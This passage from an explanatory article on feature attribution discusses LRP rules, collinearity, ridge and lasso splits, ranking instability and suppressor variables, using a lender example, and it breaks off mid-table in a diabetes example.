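By this definition, a group's importance can never exceed the sum of its members' importances, because contributions with opposite signs partly cancel before the signs are dropped. It can even be lower than the importance of a single member. In the paper's example, older patients are at greater risk but also take more medicine, which lowers their risk. In a simulation with a million cases and two features that had opposite effects, the group's importance fell towards zero as the correlation between the features rose.

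Grouping can also show that features matter together even when their separate shares are small. The same paper predicts symptoms of depression in adolescents from 154 measurements. Emotional stability was the most important single measurement, but five of the nine groups were more important. The life events and trauma group ranked first, although many of its features ranked low individually because they were correlated and the model had spread the signal across them.

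There is no neutral way to decide what counts as one feature, so absolute shares should come with a list of the features the author merged or split. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item reporting checklist that includes how features are grouped, the baseline and any transformation applied for display.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The problem of small totals is more serious in a neural network, where a method may have to divide up contributions many times. Bach and colleagues introduced *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) to show which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. LRP first gives the output unit a *relevance* equal to the network's output. It divides that relevance among the units that feed the output unit, then divides each of those units' relevance among the units that feed it, and so on back to the pixels.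 If a unit feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them.

The basic rule divides a unit's relevance R by signed shares:

relevance sent to input i = (weight × value of i) / (the unit's total) × R

The total here is the unit's weighted sum, including its intercept. Bach and colleagues point out that the relevances can become arbitrarily large when this total is small. The algorithm then multiplies them by the shares in the next layer down, so one near-zero total can distort the relevances in all the layers below.

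Suppose the lender's formula is one unit in a network, with a relevance of 1 to divide. An applicant with 5.8 years in the job and otherwise the same record has contributions of 4.0, −2.9 and 2.0. Adding the intercept of −3 gives a total of only 0.1.

| Rule | Late payments | Years in job | Prior default | Intercept | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40 | −29 | 20 | −30 | 1 |
| Epsilon (ε = 0.1) | 20 | −14.5 | 10 | −15 | 0.5 |
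| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = −1) | 1.33 | −0.49 | 0.67 | −0.51 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 1, β = 0) | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

The *epsilon rule* adds a small number ε to the total if the total is positive or zero and subtracts ε if it is negative, which moves the denominator away from zero. In the example, this doubles the denominator from 0.1 to 0.2 and halves every relevance. For the running applicant, whose total is 1.0, the same ε would remove only about 9% of the relevance. The rule therefore removes the largest share where the contributions nearly cancel. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) describes this removal as the purpose of the rule, while *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) considers it an obvious drawback, because LRP is supposed to conserve relevance from layer to layer.

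Researchers choose very different values of ε. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses 0.1 in every layer to reduce the influence of units with small totals, and obtains a smoother result. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses 10⁻¹⁶, which prevents division by exactly zero but would leave the 40 in the table at 40. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) warns that very deep models can have numerical problems even with the epsilon rule.

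The *alpha-beta rule* treats positive and negative contributions separately:

relevance sent to input i = (α × i's share of the positive contributions + β × i's share of the negative contributions) × R

The two numbers must satisfy α + β = 1, and an intercept counts with the contributions that share its sign. (Some papers, including *ECQx* (2021), put a minus sign in front of β and write the condition as α − β = 1.) Contributions with the same sign can't cancel, so the denominators in the example are 6.0 and −5.9 instead of 0.1, which keeps the relevances to a reasonable size.

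With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule gives positive-only shares, with the same weakness. *ECQx* uses relevance to guide the compression of a network into low-precision weights, many of them zero. It avoids this setting for its convolutional layers because parts that contributed only negatively might receive no relevance. With α = 2 and β = −1, negative contributions count, but the positive side always receives 2R and the negative side −R, whether the evidence was nearly even or overwhelmingly on one side. According to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, users also have to adjust α, β and ε to suit their dataset.

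The denominator can also be zero even when positive and negative contributions are separated. If a unit has no negative contributions, each input's share of the negative total is zero divided by zero. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* found the alpha-beta rule quite unstable when many inputs or weights were zero, unless β was also zero, and chose the epsilon rule instead.

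Separating the signs doesn't help either if each side is still divided by the combined total. *DLBacktrace* (Sankarapu, Chitroda and colleagues, 2025) adds up a unit's positive and negative contributions separately, then divides each sum by the total of both plus the intercept. For the applicant with 5.8 years in the job, the positive side would get 6.0 / 0.1, or 60 times the unit's relevance.

### Percentages for a whole model

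Each percentage so far describes one prediction. Software often displays percentages for an entire model. These percentages measure something else and can rank the features differently.

One common measure is the average absolute contribution across the dataset, usually with centred contributions. Suppose the lender's applicants differ from the mean by an average of 1.8 late payments and 2.4 years in the job. The average absolute contributions are then 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 for late payments and 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.20 for years in the job. Prior default contributes −0.2 for nine applicants in ten and 1.8 for the tenth, so its average absolute contribution is 0.36.

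Another measure is each feature's share of the score range, which is the difference between its highest and lowest possible contributions divided by the sum of these differences for all features. If late payments run from 0 to 10 and years in job from 0 to 20, the differences are 8, 10 and 2.

| | Late payments | Years in job | Prior default |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant (absolute, centred) | 47% | 0% | 53% |
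| Average absolute contribution | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| Share of score range | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The prior default was the largest factor for this applicant but is the smallest for the model as a whole, because most people don't have one. Years in job ranks first by range because a few people have spent 20 years with the same employer. It ranks second by average because most people are closer to the mean of four years.

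MathWorks' *Interpretability and Explainability for Credit Scoring* calls the share of the score range a "traditional" approach. Its example is a *scorecard*, a table that lists the points for each of a customer's characteristics. A customer can get from 71.8 to 173.5 points for age, a difference of 101.7. The differences for all five characteristics add up to about 278 points, so age's share is 36.6%. Residential status has the smallest share, 6.9%, with points from 97.3 to 116.4.

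In the same example, one customer scored 417. If we divide each characteristic's points by that score, residential status comes first, with 97.3 points or 23%, while age has only 17%. But every customer gets at least 97.3 points for residential status, so this method makes the characteristic with the least influence on scores look like the most important. If we instead compare the customer's points with the maximum possible, the customer lost 101.7 points on age and 19.1 on residential status, which are 40% and 8% of the total shortfall.

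Ranges are also sensitive to extreme cases. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital losses ranked eighth by average absolute contribution but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Their paper, *Summarize with Caution*, suggests a "typical range", from the 5th to the 95th percentile, for anyone who wants to ignore such outliers.

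Averages can also mislead in the other direction, because a feature that contributes a lot for a few people and hardly anything for the rest can have a large average. Capital gains ranked third by average absolute contribution, at 0.73, but were among the three largest contributions for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%.

Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers, all of whom used rankings by average absolute contribution in their work. The researchers then showed seven of them the same model with its features ranked in four ways. These participants became less certain that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped, and some used the disagreements between rankings to find outliers or likely errors in the data. They also worried about the time needed to compare several rankings. Other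 measures divide the variance of the outcome among the features, which is difficult when features are correlated.

### Shares of the score and changes in probability

A percentage of a logistic score is easy to mistake for a percentage of the probability. The running applicant has a 73% probability of default, and late payments have an absolute share of 50%. It is tempting to multiply the two and attribute 37 percentage points of the risk to late payments. The formula gives a very different answer if we set each feature to zero in turn:

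| Change | Score | Default probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 73% | |
| No late payments | −3.0 | 5% | −68 points |
| No prior default | −1.0 | 27% | −46 points |
| No years in job | 3.0 | 95% | +22 points |

Removing only the late payments lowers the probability by 68 points, not 37, and removing only the prior default lowers it by 46. These differences can't be shares of the probability either, because they add up to 114 points and the applicant's probability is only 73%. Removing both lowers it by 72 points.

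Years in job and the prior default have contributions of the same size, so each has an absolute share of 25%. But removing one changes the probability by 22 percentage points, while removing the other changes it by 46. The logistic curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%, so a change of 2.0 in the score has the most effect when the probability crosses 50%.

For the same reason, the same contribution can change one applicant's probability a lot and another's very little. Someone with ten late payments but otherwise the same record as the applicant in the running example has a score of 5.0 and a default probability of 99.3%. Clearing the prior default would lower either applicant's score by 2.0, but the probability for the applicant with ten late payments would fall by only four percentage points, to 95.3%.

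A lender that wants shares of the probability could use a model whose contributions add up in probability. *Are logistic models really interpretable* (2024) argues that people find explanations in log-odds hard to interpret, and presents a way to convert a trained logistic model into one that is additive in probability, without retraining. On public credit datasets, the converted models were very slightly worse at classifying borrowers. The loss in calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual default rates) was somewhat larger but still small. The converted model is a different model, so its contributions would explain a lender's decisions only if the lender used it to make them.

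## Why are contributions unstable when inputs are correlated?

The baseline and percentage calculations so far used weights that were already known. But a lender has to estimate its weights from past loans, and if two inputs carry almost the same information, those loans may provide very little evidence for how to divide the weight between them.

Suppose the lender buys records of prior defaults from two credit bureaus, A and B, and puts each bureau's record into the model as a separate feature. The bureaus nearly always agree, and a default that both have on file should add 2.0 to the score. The running applicant has such a default, so both features have a value of 1. Many pairs of weights give the right total:

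| Weights (A, B) | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Sum | Absolute shares of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% / 0% |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% / 50% |
| 5, −3 | 5 | −3 | 2 | 62.5% / 37.5% |

The applicant's score is 1.0 with any of these pairs, but with the third, a default on file at bureau B appears to lower the risk. The choice of pair also changes the shares of features unrelated to the bureaus. Late payments have an absolute share of 50% of the whole score with either of the first two pairs, but 29% with the third.

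The three models give different scores only when the bureaus disagree. If bureau A alone had the applicant's default on file, the predicted default probability would be 73%, 50% or 98%, depending on the model. If each bureau reports a default for one applicant in ten and the correlation between their records is 0.95, they disagree about only about 9 applicants in 1,000. The lender can learn how to split the weight only from those applicants. *Collinearity* is correlation among inputs strong enough to leave their separate weights poorly determined.

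### Variance inflation

The usual measure of the damage is the *variance inflation factor*:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the proportion of a feature's variance that a linear model can predict from the other features. The factor is how many times larger the variance of the feature's estimated weight is than it would be if the feature were uncorrelated with the others. With only two features, R² is their correlation squared. At a correlation of 0.95, R² is 0.9025 and the factor is 1 / 0.0975, or about 10.3. The *standard error*, which is the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated samples, is multiplied by the square root of that, about 3.2. The formula is for ordinary least squares. Logistic regression has the same problem, but the factor differs.

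A standard error of 0.3 without the correlation would rise to about 0.96 with it. If the true weights were (1, 1), a lender could then easily estimate (2, 0). An estimate of (5, −3) would be very unlikely, but at a correlation of 0.99 the standard error would be 2.1, and both of those weights would be within two standard errors of their true values.

*Collinearity and ridge regression*, a page from the 2025 university course BSMM 8740, simulates a more extreme case. It repeatedly fits a model to two near-copies of one quantity. The weights average 2.99 and 3.01, but their standard deviations are about 17 and 9 (variances of 304 and 76). The average over many fits is fine, but someone with a single dataset gets only one fit, in which a weight could easily have the wrong sign.

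### Age, experience and wages

The wage data from scikit-learn show the same thing with real inputs. The model predicts the logarithm of hourly wages and has a weight of +0.035 per year for experience and −0.031 per year for age, although older workers in the data tend to earn more. The scikit-learn example refits the model 25 times, each time on a different four fifths of the data. Experience had a positive weight and age a negative one in some fits, and the signs were reversed in others. Dropping age from the model made the weight on experience much steadier.

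The correlation between age and experience may only partly explain the instability. For each of the five workers that scikit-learn lists, age is exactly education plus experience plus 6, and the averages for all 534 workers fit this rule to within 0.01 years. Someone probably calculated experience from the other two. If so, the data contain almost no information about how to divide the weight among the three features, and a variance inflation factor based on age and experience alone would understate the problem.

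We can use the rule to drop age from the model. Adding its weight to the weights on education and experience, and adjusting the intercept for the 6, leaves the predictions almost unchanged. The table shows the centred contributions for the first worker on the list, who is 35 and has 8 years of education and 21 of experience.

| | Fitted weight | Contribution | Rewritten weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
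| Education | 0.055 | −0.275 | 0.024 | −0.120 |
| Experience | 0.035 | +0.111 | 0.004 | +0.013 |
| Age | −0.031 | +0.057 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −0.11 | | −0.11 |

Experience contributes over eight times as much in the first version as in the second. Even the weight on education, which seemed stable, falls by more than half.

### How ridge and lasso settle the split

Many training methods add a penalty for large weights, which makes one division of the weight better than the others. The two most common are *ridge* and *lasso*:

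ridge minimises: prediction error + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

lasso minimises: prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the two bureaus, the sums in brackets are:

| Weights (A, B) | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, −3 | 34 | 8 |

If the two records were identical, ridge would therefore divide the weight equally. Lasso would rule out (5, −3) but leave a tie between the other two pairs. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove both results for identical inputs, and show that with lasso any split of the total is equally good as long as the weights don't have opposite signs. (Both penalties also shrink the total to somewhat below 2.)

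When features are near-copies rather than exact copies, lasso tends to keep one and discard the rest, according to the guide to glmnet, a software package for both methods. Small chance differences in the training data can decide which one it keeps. Kremers (2024), in *Lasso and Ridge, Model and Coefficient stability*, notes that repeating an input leaves a lasso model's predictions unchanged, though the weights may shift. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows how to calculate each feature's lowest and highest weight when lasso has several equally good solutions. This range at least identifies the features that every solution includes.

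In the wage example, ridge gave age and experience small positive weights that varied much less from fit to fit. Lasso dropped one of the two, but their weights still varied a lot. Both models predicted wages about as well as the original.

The equal split in the ridge weights comes from the penalty, so their stability does not show that they are right. If bureau B copied bureau A's files and sometimes made mistakes, the true weights would be (2, 0), but ridge would still pull them towards (1, 1).

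The split can even depend on how the lender stores the data. When one input is a multiple of another, ridge divides the weight in proportion to their scales, and lasso puts all of it on the input with the larger scale (Kempe and Rosenberg, 2019, lecture slides). Suppose bureau B records a default as 2 instead of 1. The ridge weights would be about 0.4 and 0.8, so the applicant's contributions would be about 0.4 and 1.6, and the shares would go from 50/50 to 20/80. With lasso they would be 0/100. Software can prevent this by putting the features on a common scale before training, as glmnet does by default, but the penalty still determines the split.

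### An impossibility theorem for rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance. It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that training might produce. It is *complete* if it orders every pair of features, without ties.

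The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training could produce one model that gives more importance to the first and another that gives more to the second. This assumption is called the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

The proof compares two models, one with weights of (2, 0) on bureaus A and B and the other with weights of (0, 2). A complete ranking has to put one bureau first, say A. If the ranking is stable, A also comes first for the second model. But that model puts all its weight on B, so the ranking is not faithful to it. Putting B first leads to the same contradiction with the first model.

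The result depends mostly on the assumption, which the paper supports with a symmetry argument. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model produces an equally accurate model with their importances reversed. The paper lists three exceptions: uncorrelated features, a training method that always produces the same model, and a method with a built-in preference for certain features.

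The first of these is doubtful, because two uncorrelated features with equal true weights would also swap order from sample to sample, since their estimated weights are never exactly equal. Correlation matters because it makes the swaps larger and extends them to features whose true weights differ. One of the paper's simulations supports this. At a correlation of 0.5, a difference of 0.2 between the true effects was enough to stop the swaps, but at 0.95 the order still swapped 27% of the time with a difference of 1.0. The exact thresholds are uncertain, since two of the paper's simulations at a correlation of 0.9 found swap rates of 48% and zero for the same difference of 0.2.

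The main experiments use neural networks and boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees. One experiment used 50 boosted-tree models trained on a breast cancer dataset with different random seeds and data splits. Two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in the importance ranking 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed places only 2% of the time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 52 had at least one correlated pair whose order reversed in more than 10% of the models.

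In a lending simulation with five correlated types of income, 43% of 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different main reason from at least one of 25 models. But real data on 32,581 Lending Club loans contained no unstable pairs, even though several features were correlated, because the correlated features differed enough in importance. Correlation is therefore a reason to check the ranking, but it doesn't prove that the ranking is unstable.

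For one fixed linear model, the theorem changes very little. The contributions are exact, and anyone can rank them. Caraker and colleagues say that their result describes the set of possible models, not a single deployed one. Ordinary least squares has no random seed, so it gives the same weights whenever it is fitted to the same data, unless some inputs are exact copies of each other. The theorem matters when the lender retrains on new loans, or when someone treats the ranking as a fact about borrowers.

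The theorem is also about the order of the weights, not their size. A change from weights of (1.01, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.01) counts as a reversal as much as a change from (5, −3) to (−3, 5), though only the second would matter to an applicant. With enough data, a linear model's estimated weights stabilize as long as the inputs are not exact copies of each other. If the true weights are equal, the order of the estimates keeps changing, but the contributions hardly change.

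Zou and Hastie showed that even when two inputs are identical, a lasso solution that keeps both is as good as one that keeps a single input. The paper therefore goes too far in stating that lasso keeps exactly one feature from any correlated group, however weak the correlation.

*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) gives a more practical method for linear models. The models that fit the data almost as well as the best one form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, in the space of possible weights. Collinearity between two features stretches it in the direction that moves weight from one to the other. Because a contribution is a linear function of the weights, a formula gives its lowest and highest values over the ellipsoid without refitting. A lender could then report that one feature contributed more than another only if that was true for every model in the ellipsoid.

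### Why the group's total is steadier

The three weight pairs for the bureaus disagree about everything except the sum. This is a general pattern. For two inputs on a common scale with correlation r, the variances under ordinary least squares are proportional to:

each weight: 1 / (1 − r²)

the difference between the weights: 2 / (1 − r)

the sum of the weights: 2 / (1 + r)

| Correlation | Each weight | Difference | Sum |
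|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 40 | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 200 | 1.01 |

As the correlation rises, the sum of the two weights becomes *easier* to estimate. The two inputs usually go up and down together, so the data contain many examples of both changing and very few of only one changing. An overestimate of one weight therefore comes with an underestimate of the other, and the errors cancel in the sum.

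Tsao (2018), in *Average group effect of strongly correlated predictor variables is estimable*, proves a similar result for groups of any size. In one example, a classic dataset of 13 cement samples, two ingredients have a correlation of −0.97. Tsao reverses the sign of one so that they rise together, and puts both on a common scale. Their estimated weights are 27.5 and 8.4, with standard errors of 36.8 and 38.8, so we can't be confident that either is positive. The average of the two weights is 17.9, with a standard error of only 1.6. *Group least squares regression for linear models with strongly correlated predictor variables* (2018) interprets quantities like this average as the expected change in the outcome when the inputs change together.

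The total contribution of the two bureaus is therefore more reliable than either part, but only for applicants who resemble the training data. If one bureau alone reports a default, the total is 2, 1 or 5 with the three weight pairs; if the other alone does, it is 0, 1 or −3. Grouping helps least for applicants whose records conflict, perhaps because of an error.

Grouping can also fail when the group leaves out a related feature. Tsao's theorem requires the group to be at most weakly correlated with the features outside it. In the wage data, a group of only age and experience doesn't meet this condition, because education is related to both. For the 35-year-old worker, age and experience together contribute +0.17 with the fitted weights and +0.01 with the rewritten ones, and the total is stable only if it also includes education.

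The baseline also matters. For a worker with average values, the centred contributions of age and experience are zero in both versions of the model. When measured from zero instead, the two contributions total −0.51 with the fitted weights and +0.07 with the rewritten ones, because moving weight between features also changes the intercept.

### Refitting on resampled data

A lender can check for these problems by retraining the model on slightly different data. One common method is the *bootstrap*, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the original loans, with repeats allowed. The lender refits the model on, say, 200 such datasets and calculates the same applicant's contributions each time. If bureau A's contribution ranges from −1 to 3 while the total for both bureaus stays near 2, only the total is worth reporting.

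scikit-learn's version, in which each fit leaves out a fifth of the data, also reveals sign changes. But any two of its fits share most of their data, so the weights vary less than they would between independent samples. In a well-behaved linear model, their standard deviation across such fits is only about half the standard error.

Caraker and colleagues suggest testing each pair of features by dividing the average difference in their importance across the refitted models by its standard error. They treat the order as stable if the result is at least 1.96. This threshold is too lenient, because by their own formula a pair that just passes with 25 models would still be in the opposite order in about a third of them. Counting the reversals is simpler and safer. They give better advice on reporting, which is to state the total for the correlated group and add that the order within it is unreliable.

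Resampling can't show that a split comes from the training method if the method produces the same split every time. If the lender used a strong ridge penalty, the two bureaus would get nearly equal contributions in every refit, so the contributions would look stable even if bureau B had only been copying bureau A. The variance inflation factor would still be high, because it depends on the inputs and not on the fitted weights.

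## Can an input unrelated to the outcome receive a large contribution?

It can, even when the weights are exactly right. Suppose researchers use an electrode to record a brain signal, but the electrode also picks up the person's heartbeat. A second electrode picks up only the heartbeat. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example to warn against treating large weights as evidence of where a signal comes from. Input 1 is the signal plus noise, input 2 is the noise alone, and the perfect model subtracts one from the other:

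prediction = input 1 − input 2 = (signal + noise) − noise = signal

If the signal is 1 and the noise is 10, the contributions are:

| | Value | Weight | Contribution | Absolute share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 11 | 1 | +11 | 52% |
| Input 2 | 10 | −1 | −10 | 48% |
| **Prediction** | | | **1** | |

Input 2 gets almost half the credit, although the heartbeat has nothing to do with the signal. Someone who knew only input 2 could do no better than guess the signal's average. An input that is unrelated to the outcome but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input is called a *suppressor*. (Some definitions also include inputs that are related to the outcome.) More data would help if the weights were unstable, but it wouldn't help here, because no other pair of weights recovers the signal exactly.

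Changing the baseline or the type of percentage doesn't solve the problem either. If the signal and the noise both average zero, the centred contributions are still 11 and −10, so the signed shares are 1,100% and −1,000%. With positive-only shares, input 1 gets 100%, but only because the noise is positive. With noise of −10, the inputs are −9 and −10, the contributions are −9 and +10, and the suppressor gets 100%.

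The invented lender could have a suppressor too. Suppose its payment processor sometimes breaks down, so some payments arrive late through no fault of the borrower. The lender adds a feature that counts these payments and gives it a weight of −0.8, which cancels the 0.8 that each one adds to the score as a late payment. If breakdowns caused two of the example applicant's five late payments, the new feature contributes −1.6. With the other weights unchanged, the score falls from 1.0 to −0.6 and the default probability from 73% to 35%. The new feature has an absolute share of 17%, although the breakdowns are unrelated to whether people repay.

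With centring, if applicants average one such payment, an applicant with none gets a contribution of +0.8. A refusal letter could then list processor breakdowns as a reason even though the applicant never experienced one.

### Haufe's pattern transformation

The weights describe how to extract the signal from the inputs. To find out which inputs contain the signal, we need a model that runs the other way and describes how each input changes with the signal. Haufe and colleagues call the result a *pattern*, and obtain it from the weights by multiplying them by the inputs' covariance matrix, a table of every input's variance and every pair's covariance:

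pattern = covariance matrix × weights

Each entry in the pattern is the covariance between an input and the model's prediction. The full formula also divides by the variance of the prediction, but for a model with one output, this only changes the scale.

Suppose that the signal and the noise are independent and each have a variance of 1. Input 1 then has a variance of 2 and input 2 has a variance of 1. Their covariance is also 1, because they share the noise. With weights of 1 and −1, the pattern is

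input 1: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

input 2: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The pattern (1, 0) correctly shows that only input 1 contains the signal.

The method also works when the suppressor has the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, channel 1 averages 1.5 in one experimental condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and channel 2 alone 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0). Contributions are less misleading than weights here, because channel 2 varies so little that the standard deviation of its contribution is less than half that of channel 1's contribution.

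Brain researchers now use the transformation routinely. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity because the raw weights often fall on sources that only help cancel correlated noise.

However, a pattern cannot replace contributions. It is the same for every case, its entries don't add up to a prediction, and they change with the inputs' units. It can also have a large entry for an input with zero weight. For example, the records from the lender's two credit bureaus have a correlation of 0.95. If the weights are 2 for bureau A and 0 for bureau B, bureau B's entry in the pattern is 95% as large as bureau A's, although changing B's record would not affect anyone's score.

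The zero for the suppressor also depends on how the model was trained. If we fit the signal-and-noise example with a ridge penalty of λ = 0.1 added to the average squared error, the weights become 0.84 and −0.76 and the pattern becomes about (0.92, 0.08). The suppressor gets a little credit because the model no longer cancels the noise completely.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers can't know for certain which inputs in real data are related to the outcome, so they have built artificial datasets in which they do know. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated images of 8 × 8 pixels belonging to two classes. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left. A distractor unrelated to the class affected pixels in the upper left and upper right. All pixels also contained correlated random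 noise. A classifier could therefore use the upper right to remove the distractor's effect from the upper left, but any importance assigned to the right half of the image counted as an error.

The researchers created 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. At the highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate. The researchers scored each explanation method by its AUROC. Here, that is the probability that the method assigns more importance to a randomly chosen pixel from the signal area than to one from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

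Haufe's pattern scored close to 1 at the highest signal strength, as did three related methods that also use the correlations in the training data. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had moderate scores. The scores of LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it, levelled off at around 0.6. Permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values and measures how much worse the predictions become, did no better. Both permutation importance and LRP even gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, where the signal was free of the distractor. In a harder version with no signal in the lower left, the methods that had done poorly did even worse.

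These scores depend on what the benchmark counts as correct. The classifiers needed the pixels in the upper right to reach their accuracy, so a method would score lower for correctly reporting that they used those pixels. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing an input's influence on the output can be useful, for example when debugging a model, but argue that it is not enough on its own because correlated inputs do not vary independently in real data.

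A second paper replaces the images with formulas. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study two inputs with correlated noise, only one of which is related to the class. The weight of the suppressor is

suppressor's weight = −c × (s₁ / s₂) × weight of the informative input

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative input and the suppressor. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the other.

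The marginal Shapley value turns out to be weight times value, as expected for a linear model whose inputs average zero, so the suppressor gets credit whenever c is not zero. LIME, permutation importance and several other popular methods also give it credit. Haufe's pattern gives it none, and neither do some measures based on how the average prediction varies with each input. (Methods that divide explained variance disagree.)

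Conditional Shapley values use the correlations but still give the suppressor credit. In the earlier example, the signal is 1 and the noise is 10. We can assume that both come from normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, although a value of 10 would then be extraordinarily rare. If we know only that input 1 is 11, the best guess for the signal is half of that, 5.5. If we know only input 2, the best guess is 0. If we know both, the prediction is 1.

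| Order | Change from input 1 | Change from input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 first | +5.5 | −4.5 |
| Input 2 first | +1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **+3.25** | **−2.25** |

Input 2 now has an absolute share of 41% instead of 48%. It doesn't help predict the outcome on its own, but it receives this share because the model uses it to correct the guess based on input 1.

### Patterns for single cases, and whitening

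Haufe's transformation gives one pattern for a whole linear model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts it to single predictions from non-linear models. The paper's method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model near the case being explained, such as LIME's. It then measures how each input varies with the approximation's output in the training data, giving more weight to data close to the case.

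The researchers tested PatternLocal on 64 × 64 images of simple block shapes, some with correlated backgrounds that could act as suppressors, and on brain scans with artificial lesions. It clearly outperformed the other methods in most of the nonlinear tests. Edge detectors, which find sharp boundaries without using the model, did as well or better in a test with moving and rotating shapes on a correlated background, but they did not have this advantage on the brain scans. The researchers tuned every method's settings on separate images with known answers, which is a fair way to compare the methods but is impossible with real data. PatternLocal also needs enough training data similar to the case being explained, and it works best when each input means the same thing in every case, as in aligned medical scans.

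Suppressors depend on correlations between inputs, so one can also try removing the correlations before training. *Whitening* replaces the inputs with combinations of them that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five such transformations with 16 explanation methods in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*. On images with correlated backgrounds, the best three brought average performance close to the level for uncorrelated backgrounds, although the improvement varied by method and model.

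None of those three removes the suppressor in the two-input problem. The only one that does is *partial regression*, which replaces each input with the part of it that the others can't predict, and this was among the two weakest on the images. The signal-and-noise example shows how it works, and why the result needs care:

new input 1 = input 1 − input 2 = signal

new input 2 = input 2 − ½ × input 1 = ½ × (noise − signal)

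A model can now predict the signal perfectly from new input 1, with a weight of zero on new input 2. But new input 1 already contains the subtraction that the old model performed, and new input 2 is no longer unrelated to the signal. The contributions look cleaner partly because the inputs are now different quantities. Clark and colleagues point out that, with many inputs, whitening may have to mix informative and uninformative parts into the same new feature.

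### Watermarks on cats and dogs

An explanation might highlight something irrelevant for reasons other than suppression. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, which made it uninformative, but it could still act as a suppressor because a network could use it to correct the pixels underneath. In the third, the training photographs had no watermarks.

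The networks trained with the useful clue relied on it. Their AUROC, here the probability of ranking a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when tested on images with uninformative watermarks. An explanation method that shows what a network has learned should therefore give the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others.

Five popular methods largely failed to distinguish watermarks that had been informative in training from those that had not. Adding a watermark to a test image roughly doubled the relative importance of that area in all three conditions. Whether the watermark was present explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method. Whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark's importance was highest in networks trained without watermarks.

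These results suggest that conspicuous features matter more than suppression, at least for these networks and methods. The researchers also inverted the numbers that encode brightness, without changing how the images look. For two of the methods, the watermark then lowered the area's importance instead of raising it. Weight times value could show the same reversal, because inverting the encoding moves the baseline from black to white.

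### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give a medical example of suppression. A clinic measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but its patients have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In the simulation,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + random variation

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the others. Breakfasts average 60 grams of carbohydrates and are unrelated to who has diabetes. Given the simulation's standard deviations, 25 grams for carbohydrates and 10 for the random variation, the best possible prediction is a logistic regression:

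log-odds of diabetes = 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrates − 43.7

Suppose a patient has a glucose reading of 145 after eating 100 grams of carbohydrates.

| | Patient | Average | Weight | Centred contribution |
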